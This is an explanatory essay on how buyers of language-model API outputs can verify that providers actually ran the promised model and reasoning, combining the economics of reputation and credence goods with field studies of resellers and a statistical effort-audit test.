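# Verifying the computation behind traded AI outputs, and when a provider and a buyer gain by faking it

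## What is sold when AI outputs are traded, and what the buyer cannot see

A large language model is a program that writes text, computer code or mathematics one small piece at a time. Running a big one takes many expensive chips, so most people and firms that use such models buy responses from a company that runs them. They buy through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on someone else's computers. The customer picks a model from a price list, can pay for more reasoning before the answer, and receives a text and a bill. The customer mostly has to trust that the company ran that model and did that much reasoning. Verifying the computation means getting evidence of this, so that the customer relies less on trust.

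The provider is the company that runs the model and sells its responses. A first-party provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, also developed the model. Many other providers run models whose developers have published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The buyer pays the provider for a response, to use or resell. A reseller passes a customer's requests to a provider and bills the customer itself. Sometimes a relying party outside the sale, such as an insurer, a funder or a later purchaser, also pays or makes a decision based on a record that a computation took place. This computation record may be a receipt, a signature, a usage count or a certificate.

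### From request to bill

In a request to OpenAI, the buyer's software sends a prompt, the name of a model and a setting for reasoning effort, which has up to seven levels, from "none" to "max", depending on the model. The prompt reaches the model as tokens, the small units (such as a short word, part of a longer one or a comma) in which models process and generate text. The model then generates reasoning tokens to work through the request, which can number from a few hundred to tens of thousands, and the tokens of the answer. OpenAI hides the reasoning tokens from the buyer but bills them as output. A buyer who sets the token limit too low can pay for reasoning and receive no answer.

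According to an explanation on OpenAI's developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer are billed as about 3,300 output tokens. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, the response to a 1,000-token prompt would cost 17.5 cents, including 15 cents for reasoning text that the buyer never sees. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model on the same list, would have cost less than half a cent for the same token counts. List prices are not the provider's costs, but the forty-fold gap suggests that a provider could save a lot by secretly substituting the small model.

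Anthropic's practice is similar. According to *Thinking*, a page of documentation for its Claude models, the company never returns the raw reasoning. It returns a summary written by a different model or, by default on its newer models, no readable reasoning. The response also carries an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the buyer can send back in a later request but cannot read. Anthropic says it summarises to prevent misuse, and it warns buyers that the billed token count will not match the text they see.

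The buyer sees the text, the provider's statement of usage, and how long the answer took to arrive, but not the weights, the precision of the arithmetic, or the reasoning. Even for visible text, the buyer has to trust the provider's token count, because the same words can be split into tokens in more than one way. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers "Tangier, Morocco" in four tokens. The provider could claim that the model used three tokens for "Morocco" instead of one, and charge for two extra tokens.

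A dispute from July 2026 shows how much a buyer can infer without seeing the computation. In *Gpt-5.6*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer who runs chess games between models reported a charge for 466,818 output tokens on a request whose visible answer was a four-character move. The same response listed only 21,064 reasoning tokens. The customer's timings fitted the smaller figure. The larger one would have required about 2,000 tokens a second for 226 seconds, whereas speeds calculated from the reasoning counts were between 60 and 92 tokens a second for all 715 timed calls. The customer thought this was an accounting fault. OpenAI's staff asked for details and escalated the matter, but did not confirm a cause in the thread. The customer caught the discrepancy because OpenAI had supplied two figures that contradicted each other. If the figures had agreed, the customer could have checked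 them only against the response time, which a provider can lengthen at will.

### The faithful-computation assumption

Prices in this trade rest on the faithful-computation assumption, which is that the provider does the promised computation for every response. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, state a closely related assumption as a statistical hypothesis. They write P_spec(y|x) for the probability that the advertised model gives output y to prompt x, and P_actual(y|x) for the probability that the provider's service does. The provider counts as honest if the two are equal for every prompt the buyer might send.

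That hypothesis, which is about outputs, can be true even when the assumption, which is about work, is false. A provider could store one genuine response to a common question and send it to each new buyer who asked. Each buyer would hold a genuine sample from the right model, and a buyer who asked only once would have no sign that the provider had computed nothing for that request. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of where cryptography and AI meet, uses the term "computational integrity" for the stricter property that the output came from running the claimed program on the given input. The survey adds that it is not uncommon for an organisation to be suspected of running a different program from the one it claims.

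A provider that wants to spend less than it promised has several ways to do so.

- It can answer with a cheaper model than the one it sold, which is model substitution. Cai and colleagues give the example of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters in place of the version with 405 billion. The provider can also do this to a random share of requests, which makes the difference harder to detect.
- It can run the right model at lower numerical precision, storing each weight in fewer bits. Going from eight bits to four halves the data that the chip must move for each token. Galaxy's *Inference Market (and Micro) Structure*, a market study by an investment firm with stakes in some of the companies it describes, puts the gain at 1.8 times the output, at some cost in quality.
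- It can cut the reasoning short.
- It can shorten the context, meaning the material that the model takes into account. A model keeps data in memory for each earlier token, and Wu and Deng (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Token Economics*, survey methods that discard or compress the data for tokens that seem unimportant. A buyer who submits a long contract has no direct way to tell whether every clause stayed in memory.
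- It can send a stored answer to a question that resembles an earlier one.

Engineers developed several of these techniques for honest reasons, and a buyer who knows about them and pays less has no grounds for complaint. Cai and colleagues mention providers that reroute requests when a model is overloaded, which may be well intended but still violates the agreement if the provider doesn't disclose it. Other ways of saving computation don't violate the agreement. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them, and Wu and Deng note that this can preserve the large model's output probabilities exactly. A sensible reading of "promised computing" allows any shortcut that preserves those probabilities.

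Galaxy's figures suggest how much a provider could gain from lower precision. In its worked example, a provider rents a chip for $2.74 an hour, generates 1,000 tokens a second and sells them at $0.90 per million. At full use, it takes in $3.24 an hour and keeps 50 cents after rent. If four-bit weights raised its output 1.8 times and it could sell all the tokens at the same price, it would take in $5.83 an hour and keep $3.09.

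Reasoning is probably the easiest place for a provider to skimp, because providers promise only loosely how much of it a buyer will get. Anthropic describes its effort setting as "soft guidance", and OpenAI explains that its models use fewer reasoning tokens on simpler tasks whatever the setting. A buyer who asks for high effort and gets 500 reasoning tokens cannot tell whether the question was easy or the provider cut the reasoning short. Economists call this moral hazard, where one party acts out of the other's sight and bears only part of the consequences. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models it for a hired agent that secretly chooses both the model and the number of tokens.

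### When effort matters to the price

How much a buyer should care depends on what the buyer can do with the text.

Suppose a research foundation pays to have a model search for a proof of a mathematical conjecture, and the model finds one, written in a formal language that a small program can check line by line. If the proof passes, it is correct. It would be just as correct if a cheap model had found it in a few seconds, so the amount of computation behind it doesn't affect its value. The foundation may still object to being billed for tokens that were never generated, but the false bill doesn't make the proof any less correct.

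Few outputs can be checked by a program. Legal memos and summaries of the medical literature can't be, and an expert who checked one properly would redo much of the work. Buyers therefore use effort as a proxy for quality. They pay more for a strong model at a high setting because such models do better on average, and they expect the same of the particular memo they receive. This inference depends on the faithful-computation assumption. If the provider used a weaker model, the memo may still be fine, but the buyer did not get the grounds for trusting it that they paid for.

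Suppose the foundation's search fails, and it receives only a report that the model searched at length and found no proof. Ten million reasoning tokens at Astra's price would have cost $500, but anyone can write "no proof found" for free. The report is worth buying only if the search took place, because its only use is as evidence that another search of the same kind is less likely to succeed, which could spare someone the expense of running one.

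A report that a search found no proof is less useful to a reader who doubts that the search took place. Let s be the chance, before the search, that a proof is within its reach, and d the chance that a genuine search finds such a proof. After a genuine search fails, the chance that a proof is within reach falls from s to s(1 − d)/(1 − sd). With s = 0.5 and d = 0.8, it falls from 50 per cent to about 17. If the reader believes only with probability h that the search took place, and expects a faked report always to read "none found", the chance falls to s(1 − hd)/(1 − shd) instead. At h = 0.5 that is 37.5 per cent. At h = 0 it stays at 50 per cent, because the reader learns nothing from the report.

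Here, people pay for the computation record itself. The foundation might sell the report to a second foundation that is considering its own attempt, or show it to a donor as proof that it spent the money. The second foundation or the donor would then be a relying party. A single request can therefore produce either an output that needs no record or a record with hardly any output, and nobody knows which at the time of purchase.

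This problem is older than language models. When a project splits a large search among many strangers' computers and only one portion contains the answer, nearly every honest participant reports finding nothing. A participant who did no work can submit the same report. Golle and Mironov (2001) pointed out in *Uncheatable Distributed Computations* that participants who are paid for their contribution have a reason to claim credit for work they did not do.

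### Credence goods

Economists call something a credence good if the buyer cannot judge its quality even after receiving it. Medical treatment and car repair are the usual examples. A car's owner knows that it runs again but cannot tell whether the old part was worn out or whether the mechanic replaced it. An AI response is a credence good to the extent that nobody can check it. A buyer learns that code is faulty when it crashes, may discover a flaw in a legal memo years later, and may never discover that a search failed.

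Like other sellers of credence goods, an AI provider can do too little, through substitution or shortened reasoning; do too much, through pointless extra reasoning; or charge for more than it did, by inflating the token count. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) draws on field experiments with health services and repairs, and on a finding that sellers become less honest when the customer has insurance. That finding is also relevant to AI outputs, because a buyer has less reason to check what the provider did when the buyer's costs fall on a relying party.

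Two standard remedies are to let the customer see which treatment the seller provided and to make the seller liable for solving the problem. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) tested both in experimental markets where language models played the experts and the customers, and each pair met only once. Only liability worked, because the customers did not trust the experts. Pairs of humans did better than the language models when there were no rules and when the treatment was visible, but worse under liability. We can only guess how far these results apply to purchases through an API. Liability also does little when a search fails, since an honest search can find nothing too.

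### Forms of trade

Most trade today consists of providers selling directly through an API at published prices, but some goes through marketplaces. The largest part of Galaxy's evidence comes from OpenRouter, a site that connects buyers with competing hosts of the same openly published models and charges a 5.5 per cent fee on credit purchases. OpenRouter passes the buyer's effort setting to the model and lets the buyer omit the reasoning from the response. For one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Galaxy found prices from $0.435 to $1.74 per million input tokens. Hosts report their own numerical precision, and of five that charged the same price, three had not stated it. A low price may come from an efficient host or a degraded model, and the buyer has trouble telling which. By default, OpenRouter divides traffic in proportion to one over the square of the price, so a host that halves its price gets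 roughly four times the traffic, which rewards cutting costs in any way the buyer doesn't notice.

Galaxy observes that buyers cannot resell tokens, because a provider makes them on demand and the buyer uses them up on delivery. This is true of the service, but people do resell the finished text. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes middlemen who resell access to well-known models, log their customers' requests, and sell the logs as training data for other models. Whoever buys such a log is paying for a well-known model's answers but has no connection to the provider that supposedly generated them.

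Futures on standardised tokens are still a proposal. A futures contract fixes the price of something now for a later date, and *AI Token Futures Market* (Xing, 2026) proposes one for firms that worry about the future cost of AI. Each contract would cover a million Standard Inference Tokens. A Standard Inference Token is one token from any model that scores at least 86 per cent on MMLU (a test of general knowledge), 67 per cent on HumanEval (programming) and 92 per cent on GSM8K (school mathematics). The parties would settle in cash against an index of providers' prices, weighted by sales volume and adjusted for each model's capability. Xing suggests a launch in 2027 or 2028.

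The tests grade a model, but the buyer gets whatever the provider serves. Galaxy points out this weakness and reports that identical weights scored from 76 to 100 per cent on tool calls (requests from the model to other software), depending on the host. A provider could qualify with the full model, then serve a cheaper version and report its lower price to the index as the full model's price. Galaxy prefers contracts on hours of chip rental, which already have an index and a trading venue. Galaxy has invested in both. An hour on a chip is easier to define than a token, but a contract on chip time does not establish what the chip ran.

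There are also networks, such as Bittensor, that pay participants in the network's own digital currency to run models on their own machines. The industry also calls these coins tokens, but they are unrelated to the tokens that are pieces of text. In a white paper for a rival network, Product Science complains that Bittensor gives 60 per cent of its rewards to people who lock up coins, at the expense of AI work. Allen and colleagues judged in August 2026 that AI and crypto were still in the very early stages of meaningful integration, and that the mainstream AI community had yet to adopt decentralised infrastructure. A network that pays coins for recorded computing does so whether or not anyone wants the output. A participant can therefore act as both buyer and provider, or find a partner for the other role, and the coin's holders pay for the result.

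## The case for trusting a provider's reputation, and how market size affects it

A provider that sells through an API has many repeat customers. Secretly answering with a cheaper model saves it a little on each response, but if customers find out, it loses years of future profit from them. People who trust reputation expect that loss to be so much larger than the savings that no sensible provider would take the risk, so they see no need for audits, cryptography or special chips.

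Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when this reasoning holds. They assumed that no court enforces a promise of quality and that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. They also assumed that buyers discover poor quality once they use the product and tell each other at no cost, so a firm that cheats one buyer loses all its future sales of anything buyers cannot inspect beforehand. In their model, a firm keeps its promise if the present value of its future profits from honest sales exceeds the one-time gain from cheating.

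### What a provider gains and loses by cheating alone

Let c be the cost of computing one response honestly, k the cost of faking it, and n the number of responses that the provider fakes. The buyer pays the same price either way, so faking gains the provider n(c − k). Let p be the probability of discovery and L the provider's loss if it happens. On average, cheating pays when

n(c − k) > pL.

The loss L is large because cheated buyers take their business elsewhere. A buyer who shares in the gain from faking has no reason to leave, so L is smaller in that case.

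Suppose a provider sells 10 million responses a month and can save $0.015 on each by substituting a smaller model. Its customers discover this after three months, when it has faked 30 million responses and gained $450,000. Honest service would have earned it $0.01 per response, or $100,000 a month. At a discount rate of 2 per cent a month, earning that amount indefinitely is worth $100,000/0.02, or $5 million. If every customer leaves, the provider loses about eleven times what it gained. Cheating for three months would pay only if the chance of discovery were below 9 per cent.

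The same calculation applies to each month. A month of faking saves the provider $150,000 and puts $5 million at risk, so the provider does better to stay honest if the monthly chance of discovery is above 3 per cent.

Customers can also be certain to discover cheating, but only after a delay. Cai and Obara (2009), in *Firm Reputation and Horizontal Integration*, start from a firm whose customers see its true effort at the end of each period. Such a firm stays honest if a dollar one period away is worth at least a certain fraction of a dollar today. That fraction is the saving from low quality divided by the profit per sale when cheating, which in the example is 0.015/0.025, or 60 cents on the dollar. At a discount rate of 2 per cent a month, a dollar about 26 months away is worth 60 cents today. The prospect of losing customers would therefore keep the provider honest even if they took two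 years to discover the substitution.

Some facts about the market support this optimism. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied purchases through OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud. In any given month more than half of firms relied on a single model, and most firms that used several still sent over 90 per cent of their usage to one. A provider that loses such a customer probably loses nearly all of that customer's spending. Klein and Leffler add that a firm with many products has more to lose from deceiving buyers about one of them, if buyers respond by avoiding the whole range. A developer that sells chat subscriptions and programming tools as well as API access is such a firm.

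### Why honest service has to be profitable

Under perfect competition, the price only covers the cost of honest service, so a provider has no future profit to lose. Klein and Leffler concluded that at such a price firms always cheat on quality that buyers cannot inspect. Buyers who want honest service have to pay more than it costs, a premium that Klein and Leffler likened to "protection money". The premium attracts new firms, which compete for it by spending on things worthless outside the firm, such as a brand. A firm that cheats loses that investment. In the example, if the profit were $0.0009 per response instead of $0.01, the provider's future profits would be worth only $450,000, and cheating would break even despite certain discovery.

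Hosts of openly published models may be close to that position. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 such hosts in early 2025 and 90 by the end of the year, with more than 20 of them offering some of the same models. Because anyone can download the weights, hosts compete on price, and open models cost about 90 per cent less than closed models of similar measured ability. Closed models have higher and steadier prices, so their developers have more to lose from a damaged reputation.

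Reputation can give buyers little protection. In Galaxy's worked example, four-bit weights raised a host's hourly profit from 50 cents to $3.09. At the same discount rate of 2 per cent a month, that host gains by cheating unless the monthly chance of discovery is above roughly 10 per cent.

In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers know roughly what honest service costs and refuse any price too low to leave the seller a profit. OpenRouter's default routing does nearly the opposite by favouring the cheapest hosts. A cheating host can use part of its saving to cut its price, which also increases n. Klein and Leffler thought reputation unlikely to work where a cheating firm can expand its output a lot at little extra cost. Their extreme case was money, which costs almost nothing to print and which, they noted, governments usually supply. Similarly, a host that swaps in a small model can serve many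 more requests from the same chips.

The provider must also expect to stay in business. Demirer and colleagues found that the leading model usually held its place for only a few months. If the provider in the example expected its sales to shrink by 10 per cent a month, its future profit would be worth about $833,000 instead of $5 million. A host can replace a declining model with a new one and keep its customers, so this turnover probably threatens hosts less than developers. A known closing date is worse, because in its last month the firm has no later sales to protect and so it cheats. Buyers expect this and won't pay for quality that month, so the firm has nothing to protect in the month before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. Klein and Leffler point out that this reasoning fails if buyers know only that the firm will close some day. But a provider about to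 run out of money often knows its closing date before its customers do.

### Whether buyers find out

In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers learn a product's quality by using it. Many AI outputs are credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after use. *The Graded Kilobyte* (2026), a proposal for a commodity market in AI responses, argues that buyers of such goods tend to choose the most expensive option. This gives the provider a larger profit to protect, but it also increases what the provider saves by substituting a cheaper output.

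In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) ran a laboratory experiment with 936 participants and found that letting sellers build a reputation had little influence on how well the market worked. Making sellers liable for the result had a large effect. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient. An API provider probably has more to fear than a seller in a laboratory, since thousands of customers use the same model and some publish comparisons. Even so, the experiment counts against the idea that repeat business is enough when buyers cannot judge what they receive.

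Buyers can also make the opposite mistake and blame an honest provider for a run of bad answers. Cai and Obara study firms whose customers see only a noisy public signal, such as a rating. To deter cheating, customers have to leave or demand heavy compensation whenever the signal falls below a certain level. Sooner or later an honest firm has bad luck and is punished too, so no firm in their model can keep its reputation, and the extra profit it brings, forever.

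The p in the condition should therefore be how much cheating raises the chance of punishment. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (Qazi, 2026) uses this difference to model networks in which independent operators supply storage, wireless coverage or computing and a program pays them in coins. An operator that fails an audit forfeits part of a deposit and drops to a probation tier with lower pay. Operators stay honest if the forfeited deposit plus the discounted loss of future pay is at least as large as the gain from cheating divided by the added chance of failing the audit.

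In the earlier example, cheating saves the provider $150,000 a month. If it raises the chance of failing a monthly audit from 1 to 6 per cent, the provider must stand to lose at least $150,000/0.05, or $3 million, to be deterred. Its future profit of $5 million is enough. If cheating raises the chance only from 1 to 3 per cent, the required loss is $7.5 million, and the risk to its reputation is not enough on its own. If cheating does not raise the chance at all, no penalty deters it.

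Qazi considers AI services among the hardest to police, because auditors have to judge them by samples of their output. The better a substitute imitates the promised model, the less it adds to the chance of failing an audit, and that added chance can approach zero. Operators who can easily put their chips to another use are harder still to deter, since they lose less by leaving. A provider that deals with a buyer only once has no future pay to lose, so only its deposit can deter it from cheating.

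A provider can overcharge in at least one way without raising its chance of being caught. In self-consistency, a model reasons through the same question several times, stopping when a set rule is satisfied, and the provider returns the most common answer. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) shows that a provider can generate more attempts than it needs and reorder them so that each one appears necessary, making the reported sequence statistically indistinguishable from an honest one. A buyer who sees only that sequence can't detect the overcharging, so the provider's concern for its reputation doesn't deter it.

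### Providers competing for one buyer

A buyer with many requests can make providers compete for its business instead of waiting for the rest of the market to punish a bad one. *Pay for The Second-Best Service* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this as a delegation game. One user has a long series of queries, and several providers each publish a price per token. The provider that receives a query can secretly use a cheaper model and can also report more tokens than it generated. The user sees the response, pays, and judges how much it was worth.

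Cao and colleagues set each provider's price equal to its cost of honest service, so an honest provider earns no profit. By Klein and Leffler's reasoning, reputation should then give providers no reason to be honest. Cao and colleagues avoid this problem by having the user announce rules that let providers profit from a limited amount of dishonesty.

1. Every provider answers a trial batch of equal size. The user works out the average value of each provider's responses, less what they cost.
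2. The provider with the best average gets most of the remaining queries. The user tells it the runner-up's average, and it keeps the work as long as its own average does not fall clearly below that figure.
3. At the end, the user sends each provider some further queries and pays without checking the responses. The winner gets an extra batch if it met the standard throughout.

The unchecked batches reward a provider for honesty in the trial. The user expects the worst possible service on them, and sets their number so that a provider earns most by being honest in the trial. During the long middle stage, the winner does best by letting its service decline until it only just matches the runner-up's, and keeping the savings. The user therefore gets roughly the value that the second-best provider would have given if honest. The shortfall per query shrinks as the number of queries grows, so the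 rules suit a large buyer better than a small one. Cao and colleagues also prove that no rules that give providers such a reliable best strategy can guarantee the user any fixed share of the gap in value between the second-best provider and the best.

They tested the rules in a simulation with three providers, each of which could choose among three models, and a million queries about the maximum flow through a network. With their settings, each provider's trial takes about 4,000 queries. On average, the plan described above earned the best provider more than each of five alternatives, including complete honesty and complete dishonesty. In another run of up to two million queries, the user's total stayed close to the second-best value.

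This is a good result for anyone who wants to avoid verification, because the user doesn't need to see the provider's machines. But the user must be able to put a value on the responses. A program can score a network-flow problem, but not a legal memo or a report of a failed search. The rules also assume that providers don't collude. The two best providers would have a strong reason to, since a deliberately poor trial by the runner-up lowers the standard the winner must meet. The buyer also doesn't get the promised computation, because the winner is expected to substitute a cheaper model, and the rules only limit how much worse the answers can become.

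### What changes as the market grows

A large provider has more to lose by cheating than a small one, which is why people sometimes trust it more, but it also has more to gain. At a billion responses a month, 100 times the volume in the example, three months of cheating gains $45 million and the future profit is worth $500 million. Both figures have also grown 100-fold, so the provider faces the same choice. Cai and Obara make the general point that if growth scales up a firm's payoffs in every outcome, its incentive to protect its reputation does not change.

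Market size matters when part of the calculation does not grow with sales. The table compares the two sales volumes, assuming that faking is certain to be discovered after three months.

| What deters the provider | 10 million responses a month (gain from cheating $450,000) | 1 billion responses a month (gain from cheating $45 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of all future profit | $5 million: honesty pays | $500 million: honesty pays |
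| A fixed fine or deposit, with no loss of customers | $1 million: honesty pays | $1 million: cheating pays |
| The cost of starting again under a new name | $550,000: honesty pays | $30.25 million: cheating pays |
| The cost of building the means to cheat, with no penalty | $1 million: honesty pays | $1 million: cheating pays |

A fixed fine or deposit becomes trivial to a provider that is large enough. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026), a design for a network of independently owned machines, uses the provider's earnings as collateral, so a provider that does more business has more at risk. Even a deposit that starts at the right size can shrink. In *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) show that if each detected fake costs the provider only a fraction of its remaining deposit, later penalties get smaller while the saving from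 faking a query stays the same.

On the internet, a firm caught cheating can often return to the industry under a new name, which Klein and Leffler assumed it could not do. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modelled strangers who meet at random, see each other's records and choose whether to cooperate. With permanent names, the players can punish each cheat individually, and everyone cooperates. If names are free, a cheat can return as a newcomer with a clean record. The players can protect themselves by treating all newcomers badly until they have earned trust. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement achieves much more cooperation once a few players are malicious or make mistakes. An entry fee allows newcomers to start out trusted, but it shuts out people who would have gained little from taking part.

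A new seller of AI outputs might earn buyers' trust by charging low prices for a while. The figures in the table assume that a new company and brand cost $250,000 at either volume, and that the seller then forgoes three months of profit, worth $300,000 at the smaller volume and $30 million at the larger. The fixed $250,000 is what deters the smaller seller. A little-known reseller could perhaps win back its trade in three months, but a famous developer could not, because customers come to it for a model that nobody else sells under that name.

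Cheating can also require an investment. A provider trying to avoid detection might want software that recognises test questions, a second model on standby, and a way to make the two models' answers look alike. If this costs $1 million, a large provider earns the money back in a few days, but a small one may never do so. However, many providers already run small models and route requests among them for honest reasons, so their extra cost may be slight whatever their size.

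Buyers' incentive to check depends on whether the market grows by adding buyers or by each buyer purchasing more. Suppose the 10 million monthly responses are split evenly among 1,000 buyers, and a faked response is worth 1.5 cents less than a genuine one. Each buyer loses $150 a month if all its responses are faked. A $500 monthly audit isn't worth it to any one of them, though together they lose $150,000, and each would be happy for someone else to pay. If the market grows 100-fold by adding similar buyers, the joint loss rises to $15 million a month, but still no buyer has reason to pay for an audit. If the original 1,000 buyers each buy 100 times as much, each could lose $15,000 a month, so the $500 audit is worth paying for.

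More buyers mean more chances of accidental discovery. If each buyer independently has one chance in 100,000 of exposing the provider in a given month, 1,000 buyers give a monthly chance of about 1 per cent, which is below the 3 per cent needed to deter cheating in the example. With 100,000 buyers the chance is about 63 per cent. News may also travel faster. Klein and Leffler observe that the larger a firm is, the more likely a buyer's friends are to have bought from it too. But if buyers become less watchful as their numbers grow, and each one's chance of exposing the provider falls in proportion as the number of buyers rises, the total stays at about 1 per cent.

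Deliberate audits cost less per response in a large market, because the number of checks required depends on the share of responses the provider fakes, not on how many it sells. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a system for auditing model providers, relies on the fact that a provider gains little unless it cheats on a substantial share of requests. If the provider fakes 10 per cent of its responses and each check is conclusive, 29 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fake. If it fakes 1 per cent, 299 checks are needed for the same chance, whether it sells 10 million responses a month or a billion.

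A large provider can respond by faking a smaller share of its responses. Cai and Obara find that a firm serving many markets is easier to monitor as a whole, because chance variations in individual markets average out. They also find that such a firm can cheat in just one market with little effect on its overall record. At a billion responses a month, a provider that fakes 1 per cent saves the same $150,000 as one that fakes everything at the smaller volume. With $500 million of future profit at stake, faking is profitable only if it raises the monthly chance of discovery by less than 0.03 percentage points. A provider might keep the increase that small by faking responses only for customers who have never complained. An auditor making random checks would then find nothing unless the requests looked as if they came from one of those customers.

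## What measurements show about computing that was paid for and not delivered

If the reputation argument is right, providers with a famous name and years of profit to protect should deliver what they sell, while sellers with little to lose should cheat more often. Buyers can test this by checking the responses they buy, as several research groups have done. Most of their field evidence concerns resellers, which usually have the least reputation at stake. The studies mostly use the developer's own API as the standard of honest service, so they can show that a reseller delivers something different from the developer, but not that the developer keeps its promises.

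### Resellers that deliver a different model

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, studied what they call shadow APIs in *Real Money, Fake Models*. These are resellers that sell access to well-known models, do not document where they send requests, and get round the developers' regional restrictions. In the code behind papers at two 2024 conferences, 21 of the 92 projects that called a model through an API used at least one such reseller. A wider search found 17 resellers, whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 academic papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time the team finished writing. The threat of losing future customers does little to deter sellers like these.

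The team tested three of the resellers between September and December 2025, buying eight models from each. Its fingerprinting method sends a fixed set of questions and looks for the known model whose answers are most similar. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was not the model on sale. The method was right 96 per cent of the time on services the team had set up itself, so most of these mismatches are probably real. In four of the 11 cases, however, the match was a newer or larger model than the one ordered, which is hard to explain as an attempt to save money.

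The most convincing case of skimping involved DeepSeek's reasoning model. At two resellers its answers looked like those of DeepSeek's non-reasoning model, and at one of them its score on competition mathematics fell by 39 percentage points. The evidence about GPT-5 is weaker. At two resellers the fingerprint of the model sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but the mathematics score fell by only 2 to 8 points. A model that small should have done far worse, and fingerprints are less reliable for identifying which model ran than for detecting that something has changed.

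The largest gap in quality came from a model that passed the fingerprint test. On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 per cent through Google's API and about 37 per cent through the resellers. On a legal test, it scored 40 to 43 points lower through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the resellers served the real model but disabled or sharply cut its reasoning to reduce costs.

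Some of their other results don't fit that conjecture well. Less reasoning should do the most damage in competition mathematics, but there the team found no difference between Google's API and any of the three resellers. They used a model-equality test, which checks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution, and which missed 19 per cent of substitutions in trials where the team knew the truth. The three resellers' medical answers also agreed with Google's at nearly the same rate, between 49.57 and 49.65 per cent, which would be an odd coincidence if each seller had decided separately how much to cheat. Buyers got bad medical answers whatever the cause, but a common supplier or software setting seems at least as likely as cheating, and 11 of the 17 resellers run on the same open-source program or one derived from it.

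In October 2026, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (*What the Middleman Delivers*, 2026) tested newer models by buying GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both from 20 resellers, half of which charged less than the official price. They asked questions that the real model nearly always answers correctly and cheaper models often get wrong. Seven of the ten cheaper resellers and two of the other ten did clearly worse than the official API on at least one model. In the worst case, the model one reseller sold as Opus 5 got 41 per cent of answers right, compared with 100 per cent for Opus 5 bought from Anthropic.

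When Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, six resellers fell short again. Another, which charged the official price, had matched the real Astra in the first round but now scored 25 points lower. When asked who won the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature, it sometimes answered correctly and sometimes answered that nobody had won it yet. This would happen if some requests went to an older model. Wu and colleagues do not accuse anyone of substitution, because instructions that a reseller adds to a request can also make the answers worse. In an early trial, Opus's score rose from 6 to 20 out of 40 after they removed an instruction about refusing.

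*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar spread. The researchers trained a program to recognise each model from the structure and accuracy of its answers. It recognised GPT-5 in 97 per cent of responses from the official API, but the rate ranged from 13 to 97 per cent across the resellers that offered GPT-5.

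Some resellers deliver what they sell, and buyers who could identify them would have good reason to keep buying from them, but price is a poor guide. Zhang and colleagues found no relation between a reseller's price and its loss of accuracy. Wu and colleagues found a difference between cheap and expensive sellers, but it could have arisen by chance about 7 times in 100. The price premium that Klein and Leffler's argument relies on therefore gives buyers little assurance here. Academic audits also do less for reputation than they could, because Wu and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both withheld the resellers' names.

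### Testing whether the buyer got the effort

A reseller can cheat without changing the model by forwarding a high-effort request at low effort. A fingerprint test will still attribute the answer to the right model, and the buyer cannot rely on the reasoning-token count or the response time because the reseller can alter both. Lowering the effort saves money for a reseller that charges a monthly fee, while one that adds a markup to every token earns more by raising it.

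*Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, November 2026) proposes a test called SWAP, which compares a reseller with itself instead of with the official API.

1. The auditor chooses a type of puzzle that a program can score, at a difficulty where the model usually succeeds at high effort and more often fails at low effort. One example is Nim, a game in which two players take stones from heaps and whoever takes the last stone wins. The model has to find a winning first move.
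2. The auditor generates a new puzzle and sends it to the reseller twice, once at the effort the buyer pays for and once at a lower effort. A coin toss decides which request goes first.
3. A program scores both answers and records whether the high-effort answer was better, worse or equally good.
4. The auditor repeats this with new puzzles until the evidence is strong enough or the budget runs out.

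The test starts by assuming that the reseller is cheating by secretly treating both requests the same. If so, the high-effort answer should win about half the comparisons that aren't ties. For the reseller to earn a certificate, its high-effort answers have to win more often than chance would plausibly explain.

SWAP measures the evidence with an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets a fraction f of it on the high-effort answer each time. A win multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + f, a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, and a tie leaves it alone. Nobody knows in advance which fraction is best, so SWAP averages the result over every f from 0 to 1. After s wins and l losses, the evidence is

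E = ∫₀¹ (1 + f)^s (1 − f)^l df.

If the coin is fair, the expected value of E stays at 1 however long the gambler plays. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of E ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. SWAP issues a certificate as soon as E reaches 20. Because the 5 per cent limit covers the whole sequence, the auditor can check the result after every pair and stop early. Six straight wins give an E of only 18.1, and seven give 31.9. One early loss raises the number of wins required to ten.

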